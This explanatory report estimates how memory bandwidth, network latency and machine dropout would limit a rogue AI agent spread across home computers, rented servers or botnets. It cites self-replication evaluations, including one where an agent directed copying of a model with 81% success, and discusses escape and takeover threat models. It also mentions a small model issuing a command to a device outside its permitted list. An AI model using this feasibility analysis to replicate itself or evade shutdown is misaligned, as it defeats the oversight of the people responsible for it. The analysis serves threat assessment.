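# Latency, bandwidth and coherence limits on an AI agent spread across many machines

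## What it means for one AI agent to run on many machines

An AI agent is a program with a language model at its core. The program sends the model some text, and the model writes a reply that may contain a command, such as to open a file or search for a phrase. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The strongest models run in data centres, where the chips sit within metres of one another and a company can switch them off. An agent that escaped its developer's control, or that somebody released with no owner, might have no data centre and have to run on rented servers, home computers and hacked devices in several countries. These machines would have different amounts of memory, and many would have slow connections. How badly this would hamper the agent depends on a few physical quantities, which matter because of how a language model produces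 text.

### Reading and writing

A language model processes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, software picks one and adds it to the end, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so the model makes only one per step, as *APT-LLM* (2025), a paper on speeding up graphics chips, points out. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 consecutive steps. Ten machines cannot each write a tenth of it at the same time, because each tenth after the first depends on the text before it.

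An ordinary language model writes one token at a time, but there are partial ways around this. A small model can guess several tokens ahead for the large model to check together, which saves some steps. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, also describe diffusion models, which draft all the tokens at once and then refine the draft.

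A model reads tokens faster than it writes them, because the tokens of a prompt all exist before it starts and it can process them together. Engineers call the reading phase prefill and the writing phase decode. The speed of the chip's arithmetic usually limits prefill. Decode depends far more on how fast the chip can move the model's weights from memory to its arithmetic units.

### Weights, memory and the stored context

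Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta (anyone may download and run it), is old by now but is a useful example because its plain design makes the arithmetic easy. It has 70 billion weights in 80 layers. Each token goes through the layers in order, and each layer passes the next a list of 8,192 intermediate numbers, called activations. At two bytes per number, each list takes up about 16 kilobytes for one token, and the weights take up 140 gigabytes.

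To write one token, the chip has to read all 140 gigabytes of weights from memory. The cloud company Spheron (2026) calculates that this takes about 42 milliseconds on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, however fast the arithmetic is. The H100's memory bandwidth (the amount of data it can move per second) is 3.35 terabytes a second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the arithmetic units are idle most of the time because the chip uses the weights once, then loads them all again for the next step. In prefill, loading the weights once can serve thousands of tokens.

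The 42 milliseconds are a little theoretical, since an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory and could not hold this model. Memory capacity is the first limit on what a chip can run, ahead of any question of speed. The newer H200 has 141 gigabytes, which looks like just enough. But a running model also needs room for its stored context. So as not to redo its work on the earlier text at every step, the model keeps some intermediate results for each token it has read or written. This store is the KV cache, named after the "keys" and "values" that each layer saves. In Llama-3.1-70B each layer saves eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each, so one token takes up

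80 layers × 16 × 128 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 megabytes.

Larger models need more memory for the KV cache. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives a cache size of 500 kilobytes per token for Llama-3.1-405B, or tens of gigabytes for a long input.

Suppose the agent reads a 6,000-word article (8,000 tokens) and writes a 750-word summary (1,000 tokens). By the end, the cache holds 9,000 tokens and takes up about 3 gigabytes. The weights and cache together need 143 gigabytes, 2 more than the H200 has. The usual fix is to store each weight in one byte instead of two, which makes the model slightly less accurate but shrinks the weights to 70 gigabytes, leaving plenty of room for the cache.

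With this smaller version, reading the article takes about 1,100 trillion operations (two per weight per token), which is a little over a second at an H200's peak speed and perhaps two or three in practice. Writing the summary takes 15 seconds, even though the summary has only an eighth as many tokens as the article. Speed differs greatly between machines. The times in the table are the 70 gigabytes divided by the bandwidth of three kinds of storage, using Spheron's figure for the H200 and Ma and Patterson's ballpark figures for ordinary computer memory and flash storage.

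| Where the weights sit | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Time per token | Time for the 1,000-token summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 4,800 | 15 milliseconds | 15 seconds |
| Two DDR5 memory modules in a desktop computer | 102 | 0.7 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Flash card | 4 | 17.5 seconds | 4.9 hours |

These are best cases, because no real system uses its full bandwidth. They show why the weights have to be in memory for a model to be of much use. A machine can in principle run the model straight from its disk, but it would take most of a working day to produce a page and a half of text.

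Many recent models ease the bandwidth problem with a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into blocks, or "experts", and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 experts per layer and 671 billion weights, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. A machine running it therefore moves far less data per step than the model's total size suggests. The machine must still store all the weights, because the next token may use different experts, so the design helps machines with large, slow memory but not those with little memory.

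Another advantage of a data centre is that a chip can work on many tasks at once, reading the weights once per step for all of them. Each user still needs a separate KV cache, as *What is your GPU waiting for?*, an explainer from the Belgian research institute imec, points out. An H200 with the one-byte Llama has room for about 24 tasks the size of the summary. Each step then moves 70 gigabytes of weights and 71 of cache and takes 29 milliseconds, so each task runs at half speed, but the chip's throughput (its total output over all tasks) rises from 66 tokens a second to about 820. A small machine with room for only one task misses nearly all of that gain. Data centres also often use separate servers for reading and writing, each suited to its phase, whereas personal computers often have to do both on the same hardware, according to *HyPAIC* (2026), a design study for such machines.

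### Latency and bandwidth between machines

Once a job involves more than one machine, the connection between them matters too. The time for a message to arrive is roughly

latency + size of message ÷ bandwidth of the link.

Latency is the delay before data starts to arrive, and distance sets a minimum for it. Light in glass fibre takes about 40 milliseconds to travel 8,000 kilometres, and buying better equipment won't change that. Bandwidth here is how much data the link carries per second. A good home connection of 100 megabits a second carries 12.5 megabytes a second, nearly 400,000 times less than an H200 GPU's memory delivers.

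Latency accounts for almost all of the time it takes to send a small message. On that home connection, the 16 kilobytes of activations for one token take 1.3 milliseconds to transmit, on top of the 40 milliseconds of delay. The 70 gigabytes of weights take an hour and a half to transmit, which makes the delay negligible. Fetching the weights over such a link for each token would be impractical, so they have to stay where they are while the machines exchange something smaller.

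### Three ways to spread an agent

The data that machines must exchange depends on how the agent is spread out. One possibility is a split model, in which the layers of a single copy lie on several machines. Four home computers, each with a 24-gigabyte graphics card, could hold the one-byte Llama at 20 layers apiece. To read the article, the first computer runs its 20 layers on all 8,000 tokens and sends 131 megabytes of activations to the second, which runs its own layers and sends the results to the third, and so on. For every token of the summary, 16 kilobytes cross each of the three links, and the last computer sends the chosen token back to the first to begin the next step. The whole summary puts only 16 megabytes on each link, but it takes 4,000 messages, each of which has to arrive before the next can leave. At 40 milliseconds a message, the delays alone add up to 160 seconds, whereas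 one H200 finishes the entire job in 15 seconds.

Ma and Patterson find that latency matters more than bandwidth for the small, frequent messages of decode, even inside data centres. Between continents the delays are thousands of times longer. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, notes that decode slows down when the KV cache has to come over a network, so each computer in a split model keeps the cache for its own layers. If one of the four computers drops out, a quarter of the weights and a quarter of the stored context are lost, and the other three can do nothing until a replacement has loaded the missing layers and the model has read the text again.

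Splitting a model across many machines is attractive because no single machine needs much memory. *Claude团队又搞事*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026), reports that William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic put two layers of a 26-billion-weight model on each of 15 television boxes, which cost $55 apiece and had 4 gigabytes of memory each. With the boxes close together on one local network, the model generated 0.39 tokens a second.

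An agent can also spread as many full copies, each a complete model on one machine or one tightly connected cluster. The weights must cross the network once for each new copy, which for the one-byte Llama means sending 70 gigabytes, or an hour and a half on the home connection. If the model is open-weight, the new machine can download them from a public site instead of an existing copy. After that, writing the summary requires no network traffic if the article is already on the machine, and about 40 kilobytes of text if it is not. The distance between machines no longer affects how fast the agent writes. However, each machine or cluster needs enough memory to hold the entire model, and none of the four home computers in the split model has enough.

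Four full copies of a model can summarise four articles in the time one copy takes to summarise one, but to summarise a single article four times as fast, they have to divide it up, coordinate and merge the results. Coordinating in text takes the least bandwidth. The cache that a copy builds while reading the article takes up 2.6 gigabytes, about 70,000 times as much as the article itself, so on a slow link it is better to send the text and let the other copy read it again. The copies share only what they send each other, so once they start different tasks, each has its own context. "One agent" is then a loose name for a set of programs with the same weights and perhaps the same instructions. These programs can all keep running without remaining coherent, that is, without continuing to pursue the same goal by compatible plans.

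Most of these calculations don't apply to the remaining arrangement, a hosted-model agent. The agent's program can run anywhere, even on a phone, and calls a model that a company hosts in its own data centre. To summarise the article, the agent uploads 36 kilobytes and receives about 5 kilobytes of text. Even if it took 20 steps and sent the article again each time, it would upload less than a megabyte. To copy itself, it has to move only its program, instructions, notes and account credentials, typically a few megabytes. It can also use models whose weights have never left the company. But it depends on that company for every token, and the company receives everything the agent sends to the model and can close its account.

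An agent could mix these arrangements. For example, it could keep a full copy of a small open-weight model in reserve in case a hosting company closes its account.

### Where the worry comes from

The term for what such an agent would be doing, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), dates from 2023. In March of that year, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, published a first note on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023). The team later became the independent organisation METR. Later in 2023, Megan Kinniment and colleagues on the team set out the method in full. They defined ARA as an agent's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to novel challenges it meets in the wild. They were concerned that nobody could easily predict or control the damage from a robust form of ARA, or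 even put an upper bound on it.

Researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks, with no human allowed to step in and fix small errors. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In a closely supervised phishing task, agents sometimes drafted the emails and partly built a fake login page, but they made serious mistakes. The researchers concluded that casual users of those models were unlikely to be able to create a dangerous autonomous agent.

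*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of 86 tasks in 20 families from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), divides replication into obtaining weights, getting them to run on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping control of the machines. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the families, but it could not pass identity checks or set up copies that would last. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, 2026), agents carried out the whole copying process on vulnerable machines. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 directed the copying of an open-weight model, 81% of attempts succeeded, and a successful copy could go on to make another. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*,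 expect that small models may soon be able to replicate on cheap household devices. They think defenders would struggle to stop such a population, since there is no one place from which to turn off every copy, but that it might grow slowly, with a doubling time of days.

These tests mostly measure whether an agent can take each step. How much harm could follow is less settled. AISI's *RepliBench* summary gives a range from a stubborn spam bot to costly cyberattacks, and other fears go much further. The mildest of the catastrophic ones is a population of copies that pays for its own computing power and grows faster than defenders can remove it. A worm that carries a model could spread through millions of hacked devices. Thousands of copies might attack a country's infrastructure together or try to seize power, which would require them to keep to one plan. An escaped agent might train better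 versions of itself outside any laboratory. A single capable copy might be enough to cause a catastrophe if it helped someone make a biological weapon or broke into one critical system. An agent might also subvert its developer without ever leaving the developer's own data centre, where it would run on fast chips connected by short cables.

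## Running one model split across distant machines

The four home computers in the example above can hold a model that none of them could hold alone, but the delays between them stretch a 15-second summary to well over two minutes. The same reckoning works for any model and any set of machines. Each machine has to read its share of the active weights before it can send the activations on, and the next one can't begin until they arrive, so the times add up:

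time per token = sum over machines of (active weights held ÷ memory bandwidth) + sum over links of (one-way latency + activation size ÷ link bandwidth).

Suppose each of the four graphics cards reads its memory at 1,000 gigabytes a second, roughly the speed of a high-end gaming card. Each holds 17.5 gigabytes of the one-byte Llama, so the four cards take a total of 70 milliseconds to read their shares. Three links carry activations, taking 41.3 milliseconds each, and a fourth returns the chosen token to the first computer in 40 milliseconds. Each token therefore takes 234 milliseconds, or 4.3 tokens a second, and the network accounts for 70% of that time.

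The formula is slightly simplified. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), a measurement study of four Nvidia chips, gives the standard version, which adds the KV cache to the weights because the chip reads both at every step. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study of theoretical limits, uses the longer of the memory time and the arithmetic time. For a single task with a short text, reading the weights takes most of the time, so the simple version is adequate.

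Sun, He and colleagues (2025) validated a formula of the same form experimentally in *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models*, using Petals, a system that splits models among volunteers' computers. In their version, each machine adds a full round trip of delay because Petals sends the activations back through the client (the computer that asked for the text) after every stage. Machines that pass activations directly to the next one add only the one-way delay.

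### Splitting between layers or inside them

Each of the four computers holds whole layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. The alternative, tensor parallelism, splits each layer across all the machines. They work on the same layer at once, so the time to read the weights shrinks in proportion to the number of machines. But each machine produces only part of the layer's result, so the machines have to exchange their parts and add them up before continuing, usually about twice per layer.

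In a data centre these exchanges take almost no time. Davies and colleagues assume three per layer, at 1.5 microseconds each in large systems, and calculate that DeepSeek-V3 could write 52 tokens a second for one user on 8 chips and 661 tokens a second on 128 chips. They find that exchanges have to finish in about a microsecond, or they waste the chips' memory bandwidth. Splitting by layers gives one user no similar speedup, because each token still has to pass through every layer in turn.

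Light in fibre takes about 50 milliseconds to cover 10,000 kilometres. At that distance, a model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer needs at least 120 × 50 milliseconds, or 6 seconds, for every token. If the model has 40 gigabytes of active weights, a single graphics card could read them from memory in 40 milliseconds, so adding machines could save at most 40 milliseconds per token. Sun and colleagues note that engineers generally consider tensor parallelism impractical between distant sites. Putting the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different continents has the same problem, because each layer would have to send its activations to the experts and collect the results.

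Splitting by layers takes one message per machine for each token, however many layers the machine holds. Suppose the same 60 layers are spread over 15 machines, four to each, with 25 milliseconds (5,000 kilometres of fibre) between neighbours. Each token makes 14 hops along the chain and one back to the start, taking 375 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 2.7 tokens a second. The order of the machines also matters. If 12 of the hops stay within a region at 5 milliseconds each and three cross an ocean at 50, the total falls to 210 milliseconds and the limit rises to 4.8 tokens a second.

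Real links are slower than the fibre distance suggests, sometimes much slower. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, split a model between a local graphics card and a rented one in Texas. One rental company sent all its traffic through servers in Virginia, which raised the round trip to 200–400 milliseconds and cut the speed to 1.2 tokens a second. Another company's machine in the same region had a round trip of 80–100 milliseconds and ran at 11 to 17 tokens a second.

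### One slow task or many

All these speeds are for one task. A split model can work on many tasks at once, so its total output can be far higher.

Suppose each of the 15 machines needs 5 milliseconds for its part of a token and 1.3 milliseconds to transmit the activations, with 25 milliseconds of latency per hop. One token takes 470 milliseconds, so a single task runs at 2.1 tokens a second and each machine works for about 1% of the time. Each machine can process other tasks while the first task's activations are travelling. With 94 tasks in progress, every machine is always busy and the system generates 200 tokens a second, though each task still gets only 2.1 a second. The slowest machine, or the link that takes longest to transmit its data, then limits the total rate instead of latency.

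Each machine can also process several tasks in one step, as data centres do, if it has room for their KV caches. This can greatly increase its total output. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, can generate about 145 tokens a second for one user of a 7-billion-weight model, while its arithmetic units could in principle handle roughly 10,000.

Splitting a model over long distances slows some kinds of work much more than others. An agent with thousands of independent messages to write can keep the whole chain busy. In a single long job, such as debugging a program, the steps depend on each other, so having 94 slots doesn't help. A 50,000-token job would take six and a half hours at 2.1 tokens a second, while the H200 from the earlier example would finish it in under 13 minutes.

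### Twenty servers, then home computers

An informal estimate from an online discussion of rogue agents considers a model with 10 trillion one-byte weights, a quarter of them active for any token, split across 20 rented servers with eight H100s each. For each token, the model passes 32,768 one-byte numbers between layers, or about 32 kilobytes. The servers' links run at 1 gigabyte a second, so each can carry activations for 30,000 tokens a second, which the estimate halves to 15,000 to be realistic. Each server does 250 billion operations per token (two for each of its 125 billion active weights), or 3.75 quadrillion a second at that rate. The estimate puts this at 20 to 25% of the chips' peak.

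The arithmetic is right. Eight H100s peak at about 15.8 quadrillion operations a second on one-byte numbers, which makes the figure 24%. The weights also fit, since 20 servers have 12.8 terabytes of memory. But the estimate is for total throughput and leaves out two things.

Splitting one model across distant machines limits the speed of a single task. For each token, each server takes 4.7 milliseconds to read 125 gigabytes of active weights at a combined 26.8 terabytes a second. With hops of 25 milliseconds, 20 servers need about 0.6 seconds per token, so one task gets 1.7 tokens a second.

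The other limit is memory for the KV cache. Each token spends about a second in the chain, so the system needs about 16,000 tasks in progress at once to write 15,000 tokens a second. Only 2.8 terabytes remain for their caches, or 175 megabytes per task. Llama-3.1-405B needs 500 kilobytes per token, so that is enough for 350 tokens. An agent that needs 10,000 tokens of context per task could run only about 560 tasks, which would together write around 600 tokens a second and use 1% of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Newer designs with smaller caches would do several times better. The 24% figure is realistic for reading, where one long prompt can fill the links, but not for writing long pieces of work.

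Downloadable models are smaller. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports one with a tenth as many weights. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active, according to SnipVote's *Muse Spark Open, the Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), a news digest. At one byte per weight, it fits on two of the eight-GPU servers. If it passes as many numbers between layers as DeepSeek-V3 does (7,168, or 14 kilobytes at two bytes each), the two hops take 50 milliseconds per token. Reading the active weights takes under 2 milliseconds, so one task gets 19 tokens a second. At half a byte per weight, the model fits on one server and does not need to be split.

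Because so few of this model's weights are active, the chips do less computation for each token that crosses a link. If the links run half full, as the forum assumes, the two servers would reach only 9% of their peak, compared with 24% for the larger model.

Home internet connections often run at only 20 to 500 megabits a second, according to *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026). At half a byte per weight, Muse Spark Open needs 21 home computers with 24-gigabyte graphics cards, if each card holds 20 gigabytes of weights. At 20 megabits a second, each token takes about two thirds of a second: 21 milliseconds to read the weights, 120 for transmission and 525 for latency. The 10-trillion-weight model needs 250 computers and nearly 11 seconds per token, so a page and a half of text takes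 three hours.

The table collects these estimates, all with 25 milliseconds per hop. The last column gives the most tokens per second that a link can carry for all tasks combined, however fast the machines are.

| Model | Machines | Link speed | One task (tokens per second) | Link ceiling (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion weights | 20 servers with eight H100s | 1 gigabyte/s | 1.7 | 30,000 |
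| Muse Spark Open | 2 servers with eight H100s | 1 gigabyte/s | 19 | 70,000 |
| Muse Spark Open | 21 home computers | 20 megabits/s | 1.5 | 170 |
| 10 trillion weights | 250 home computers | 20 megabits/s | 0.09 | 76 |

### Long prompts

A long prompt can be slow to send between machines, even though the activations for each token are small. At 32 kilobytes per token, the activations for 100,000 tokens total 3.3 gigabytes, which must cross every link in the chain. This takes about 22 minutes per link at 20 megabits a second. If each machine sends the activations on in pieces as it finishes them, all the links transmit at the same time and the total stays near 22 minutes. If each machine waits until it has processed the whole prompt, a chain of 20 machines takes about seven hours.

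Muse Spark Open has smaller activations, but the overlapped time is still nearly 10 minutes. A machine with a full copy of a model would need to receive only the text, about 450 kilobytes, which crosses the same link in a fifth of a second.

This matters because agents read a great deal. Each file an agent opens and each web page it fetches goes through the whole chain as new prompt tokens. With Muse Spark Open, a 5,000-token file adds half a minute on the slow links. Researchers studying split models tend to avoid this problem. For instance, Sun and colleagues deliberately studied short questions with long answers.

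### What the experiments measured

Petals was the first system to run very large models this way. Each volunteer's computer holds some consecutive layers, and the client looks for the fastest chain of computers that together cover the whole model. *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) introduced the system with BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights that was too big for almost anyone's own hardware at the time. It ran at about one token a second on consumer graphics cards.

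In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues ran BLOOM across 14 servers in Europe and North America and measured 0.83 tokens a second. The servers used a mix of gaming and workstation graphics cards, on connections of 100 to 1,000 megabits a second. The usual alternative at the time was offloading, in which one computer keeps the weights in ordinary memory or on disk and loads them into the graphics card as needed. Even with ideal hardware, offloading could produce at most 0.18 tokens a second.

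Their controlled tests can be used to check the formula. With 12 virtual servers, raising the round trip from under 5 milliseconds to 100 cut the speed from 1.24 tokens a second to 0.57, so each token took 0.95 seconds longer. Twelve extra one-way delays would add 0.57 seconds and twelve extra round trips 1.14, so the measured increase falls between the two. Lowering the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 megabits a second did not change the speed when only one task was running.

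The memory part of the formula is much too optimistic for this older software. Three A100s in one machine should be able to read BLOOM's 176 gigabytes more than 11 times a second, but they generated only 2.46 tokens a second. The estimates in the table above are therefore upper limits, and real systems will often fall well short of them.

Cunningham split smaller models, with 7 and 12 billion weights, between two machines over a link with a round trip of about 80 milliseconds. The larger model ran at 7.8 to 8.7 tokens a second. With one round trip per token, the network delay alone would have limited it to 12.5 tokens a second.

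Chen and colleagues' system, BloomBee, extends Petals and aims for total output instead of quick replies. They tested old LLaMA models with 13 to 65 billion weights on two to four machines, mostly with RTX 5090 gaming cards, and capped the links at various speeds. At 20 megabits a second, the 30-billion-weight model generated 67 tokens a second across 32 simultaneous requests, 1.76 times as many as with Petals. On three machines in California, New Jersey and Canada, with links of roughly 280 to 640 megabits a second, BloomBee reached 108 tokens a second against 89 for Petals.

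| Experiment | Model size (billion weights) | Machines | Network | Tokens per second per task | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borzunov and colleagues | 176 | 14 mixed servers | Europe and North America | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Borzunov and colleagues | 70 | 3 with a 16-gigabyte card each | 100 megabits/s, 100 ms round trip | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Cunningham | 12 | 1 local, 1 rented | 80 ms round trip | 7.8–8.7 | 7.8–8.7 |
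| Chen and colleagues | 30 | 3 with gaming cards | 20 megabits/s | 2.1 | 67 |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 | 3 with mixed cards | California, New Jersey, Canada | 3.4 | 108 |

In *PARALLAX*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a newer model, Qwen3-32B, on five RTX 5090s and two RTX 4090s in separate data centres. The average delay between machines was only 10 milliseconds, much shorter than it would be across a worldwide network. On average, their system, Parallax, completed 1.58 times as many requests per second as HexGen, an earlier system for mixed hardware. In the best case it completed 3.6 times as many, 0.40 requests per second instead of 0.11.

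None of these experiments used a model anywhere near a trillion weights or more than 14 machines, so the estimates for hundreds of home computers go well beyond them. Short links alone also don't make a split model fast. Zhou and Freeman's 15 television boxes shared one local network and still generated only 0.39 tokens a second.

### Getting more out of slow links

Good scheduling, meaning the choice of which machine holds which layers and which chain handles each request, improves performance the most for the least effort. Sun and colleagues cut Petals' inference times by 60 to 80% this way. Parallax's scheduler keeps each copy of the model within one region and uses as few machines per copy as possible, because every extra machine adds a network hop. BloomBee leaves out machines whose connections are too slow to make them worth using. Planning is also fast, with Parallax taking less than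 10 milliseconds to place the layers on 256 graphics cards.

Storing the weights in fewer bytes also removes hops, because each machine can then hold more layers. The first Petals paper calculated that one-byte weights would cut the number of 8-gigabyte graphics cards needed for BLOOM from 44 to 22 and halve the latency. BloomBee gets a similar effect by moving the KV cache from the graphics card to ordinary memory. This cut the number of machines from three to two and, on 20-megabit links, raised total output by 22%.

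Compressing the activations helps with long prompts and large batches, but much less when the model is generating text for a single task, because latency then takes up most of the time on each link. For the 100,000-token prompt that took 22 minutes at 20 megabits a second, halving the size of the activations saves 11 minutes. Petals rounds the activations to fewer bits, which halves the traffic with no noticeable loss of quality. Chen and colleagues used compression that preserves the exact values. Separating the more predictable bytes from the less predictable ones before compression shrank one model's activations to 46% of their original size. On 20-megabit links, they raised total output by 76% when they combined compression with small batches, which let each machine compute while its previous results were still in transit.

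Speculative decoding is the one technique that can reduce latency per token without moving or removing machines. A small model guesses several tokens, which travel down the chain together for the large model to check. If the large model accepts four tokens per trip, the ceiling on the 15-machine chain would rise from 2.7 tokens a second to nearly 11.

The speedup from speculative decoding depends on how good the guesses are. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports close to four accepted tokens per round in its best results and a speedup of up to 2.6 times. But the tests used models with only 8 billion weights on data-centre machines with very fast links, and accepted some of the less important tokens by a looser standard. Cunningham, using a real long-distance link, took the guesses from the main model's own intermediate results instead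 of a separate guessing model, and averaged 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per step, barely better than no guessing.

Guessing also has a price, because the activations for every guess have to cross every link, including those for the guesses that turn out wrong. Chen and colleagues derive the bandwidth below which it slows the model down. Leaving out computing time, it is

break-even bandwidth = tasks × (guesses sent − tokens accepted) × activation size ÷ ((tokens accepted − 1) × latency).

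Suppose that in speculative decoding the small model sends 16 guesses, the large one accepts three tokens and each hop takes 25 milliseconds. For one task with 16-kilobyte activations, the method saves time only above 34 megabits a second, which many home connections can reach. For 32 tasks at once, the threshold is over a gigabit. Chen and colleagues saw this effect in tests with 32 requests, where speculative decoding raised output by 12.5% on 45-gigabit links, made almost no difference at 500 megabits, and cut output from 95 tokens a second to 75 at 250 megabits. An agent with a split model can therefore use its slow links to speed up single tasks or to run more tasks at once, but it can't get the full benefit of both.

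### When a machine drops out

Home computers get switched off, and owners or defenders may remove the agent's software from them. When a machine drops out, the chain loses the layers and cache stored on it. The simplest remedy is to restart the task on a new chain, but this works badly for long tasks because another machine may drop out before the end.

Petals avoids this by having the client keep a copy of all the activations it has sent to each machine. If a machine disappears, the client finds another one with the same layers and sends it the stored activations, which the new machine uses to rebuild the lost part of the cache. The other machines don't have to repeat any work.

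Borzunov and colleagues compared Petals with the ordinary method, which restarts from scratch after a failure. They split a small version of BLOOM into four stages and made some of the messages between stages fail at random. Without failures, the ordinary method generated 1,024 tokens faster, at 15.5 tokens a second against 10.7, partly because Petals' software was less mature. When one message in a thousand failed, the ordinary method slowed to 0.48 tokens a second and Petals to 7.8. When one in a hundred failed, the ordinary method did not finish within an hour, while Petals ran at 2.2 tokens a second.

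Recovery is quick only if a replacement computer already holds the lost layers. In the four-computer Llama example, the stored activations for 9,000 tokens are about 147 megabytes, which takes 12 seconds to send at 100 megabits a second. If the replacement has to download its 20 layers first, that adds 23 minutes. Petals assumes that several servers hold each layer, so a reliable system needs much more memory than one copy of the model. Parallax gives a new machine the layers with the least capacity, and redistributes all the layers if a machine's departure leaves a gap.

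Longer chains break more often. If each computer drops out once a day on average, a chain of 21 loses one about every 70 minutes, which is tolerable with spares, but a chain of 250 loses one every six minutes. At 11 seconds per token, the 10-trillion-weight model would lose a computer every 32 tokens, and after each loss the client would have to resend the activations for the entire text so far. For a 100,000-token context on a 20-megabit link, resending takes 22 minutes, during which three or four more computers drop out. The system would rarely produce any text unless its contexts were short or its machines far more reliable.

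### Can scattered computers host a leading model?

A sceptical argument from when GPT-4 was a leading model was that no AI could escape to the internet because the computers there were too slow and the activations were too large to send between them. On this view, thousands of home computers with ordinary connections would run the model no faster than one of them running it from its own disk.

That claim was too strong even when it was made. The activations for one token take up only kilobytes, and Petals had already run a 176-billion-weight model split between continents several times faster than offloading could. The comparison with a disk is also wrong for current models. A single computer reading Muse Spark Open's active weights from flash storage at 4 gigabytes a second needs more than 5 seconds per token, while the 21 home computers need two thirds of a second.

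Muse Spark Open can run on two of Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio desktop computers, according to SnipVote, and these can sit on the same desk. This counts against the argument's other assumption, that a leading model has to be spread over many small machines. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models only about four months behind the best closed ones. An agent that can rent one suitable server, or use two expensive desktops, avoids nearly all the problems described in this section.

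The sceptic has a stronger case about the very largest models on home connections. At 10 trillion weights, a chain of home computers is too slow and breaks too often to be of much use. Companies generally don't publish the sizes of the strongest closed models, so it is hard to say how many of those models this rules out. Even with Muse Spark Open, generating 1.5 tokens a second and taking 10 minutes to read a long prompt would severely handicap an agent that has to act quickly.

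*Defense Against The Super-Worms*, a forum post, makes the opposite claim, predicting that a botnet (a network of hacked devices) could run more than one 405-billion-weight model at once. The post gives no numbers. Suppose each device can spare 2 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which it reads at 100 gigabytes a second, and has a 20-megabit-per-second uplink and 25 milliseconds of latency to the next device. Llama-3.1-405B at half a byte per weight needs about 100 such devices, so a botnet of a million has enough memory for nearly 10,000 copies, far more than the claim requires.

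Llama-3.1-405B uses all its weights for every token. Reading them takes 2 seconds in total, and the links add nearly 4 more. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes over an hour and a half, during which about seven of the devices drop out if each one does so once a day. Each copy of the model could work on several answers at once, but none of them would finish sooner. A botnet like this might write a large volume of spam, but it could not use the model to respond to a defender within minutes.

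Running a smaller model whole makes more sense for devices like these. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* calculates that a recent phone can generate up to 19 tokens a second with an 8-billion-weight model at half a byte per weight. That is over 100 times as fast as the chain of 100 devices and needs no network, though the model is much less capable.

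## Copying a model onto many kinds of hardware

A model that runs entirely on one phone needs no network while it generates text, but something must first copy its weights to the phone and get them running. An agent that spreads as full copies must repeat this for every new machine. The time each attempt takes and the share of attempts that fail determine the doubling time, which is how long the number of copies takes to double if nobody removes any.

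### Memory, weights and working software

The new machine needs enough free memory, which can be well below its total memory. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tried Google's Gemma 3 on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory that was already running home automation. The version with 1 billion weights, a 768-megabyte file, generated about 13 tokens a second. The version with 4 billion weights needed an estimated 3.6 gigabytes, but only 3 gigabytes were free. The smaller model followed simple rules, but when Saxton asked for a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it issued the command instead of refusing. A model that fits on such a device may not be reliable enough for a long series of steps.

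The machine then has to download the model's weights. Over a slow home connection of 20 megabits (2.5 megabytes) a second, it takes 33 minutes to download 5 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 9 billion weights at half a byte each. A model with 700 billion weights at one byte each takes more than three days.

| Model | Weights (gigabytes) | Transfer at 20 megabits/s | Transfer at 1 gigabyte/s |
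|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights (Saxton's test) | 0.77 | 5 minutes | under 1 second |
| 9 billion, half a byte each | about 5 | 33 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 26 billion, half a byte each | 13 | 1.4 hours | 13 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B, one byte each | 70 | 7.8 hours | 70 seconds |
| Muse Spark Open, half a byte each | 408 | 1.9 days | 7 minutes |
| 700 billion, one byte each | 700 | 3.2 days | 12 minutes |
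| 10 trillion, one byte each | 10,000 | 46 days | 2.8 hours |

Home connections usually upload more slowly than they download, so a new machine will often get an open-weight model faster from a public site than from the copy installing it.

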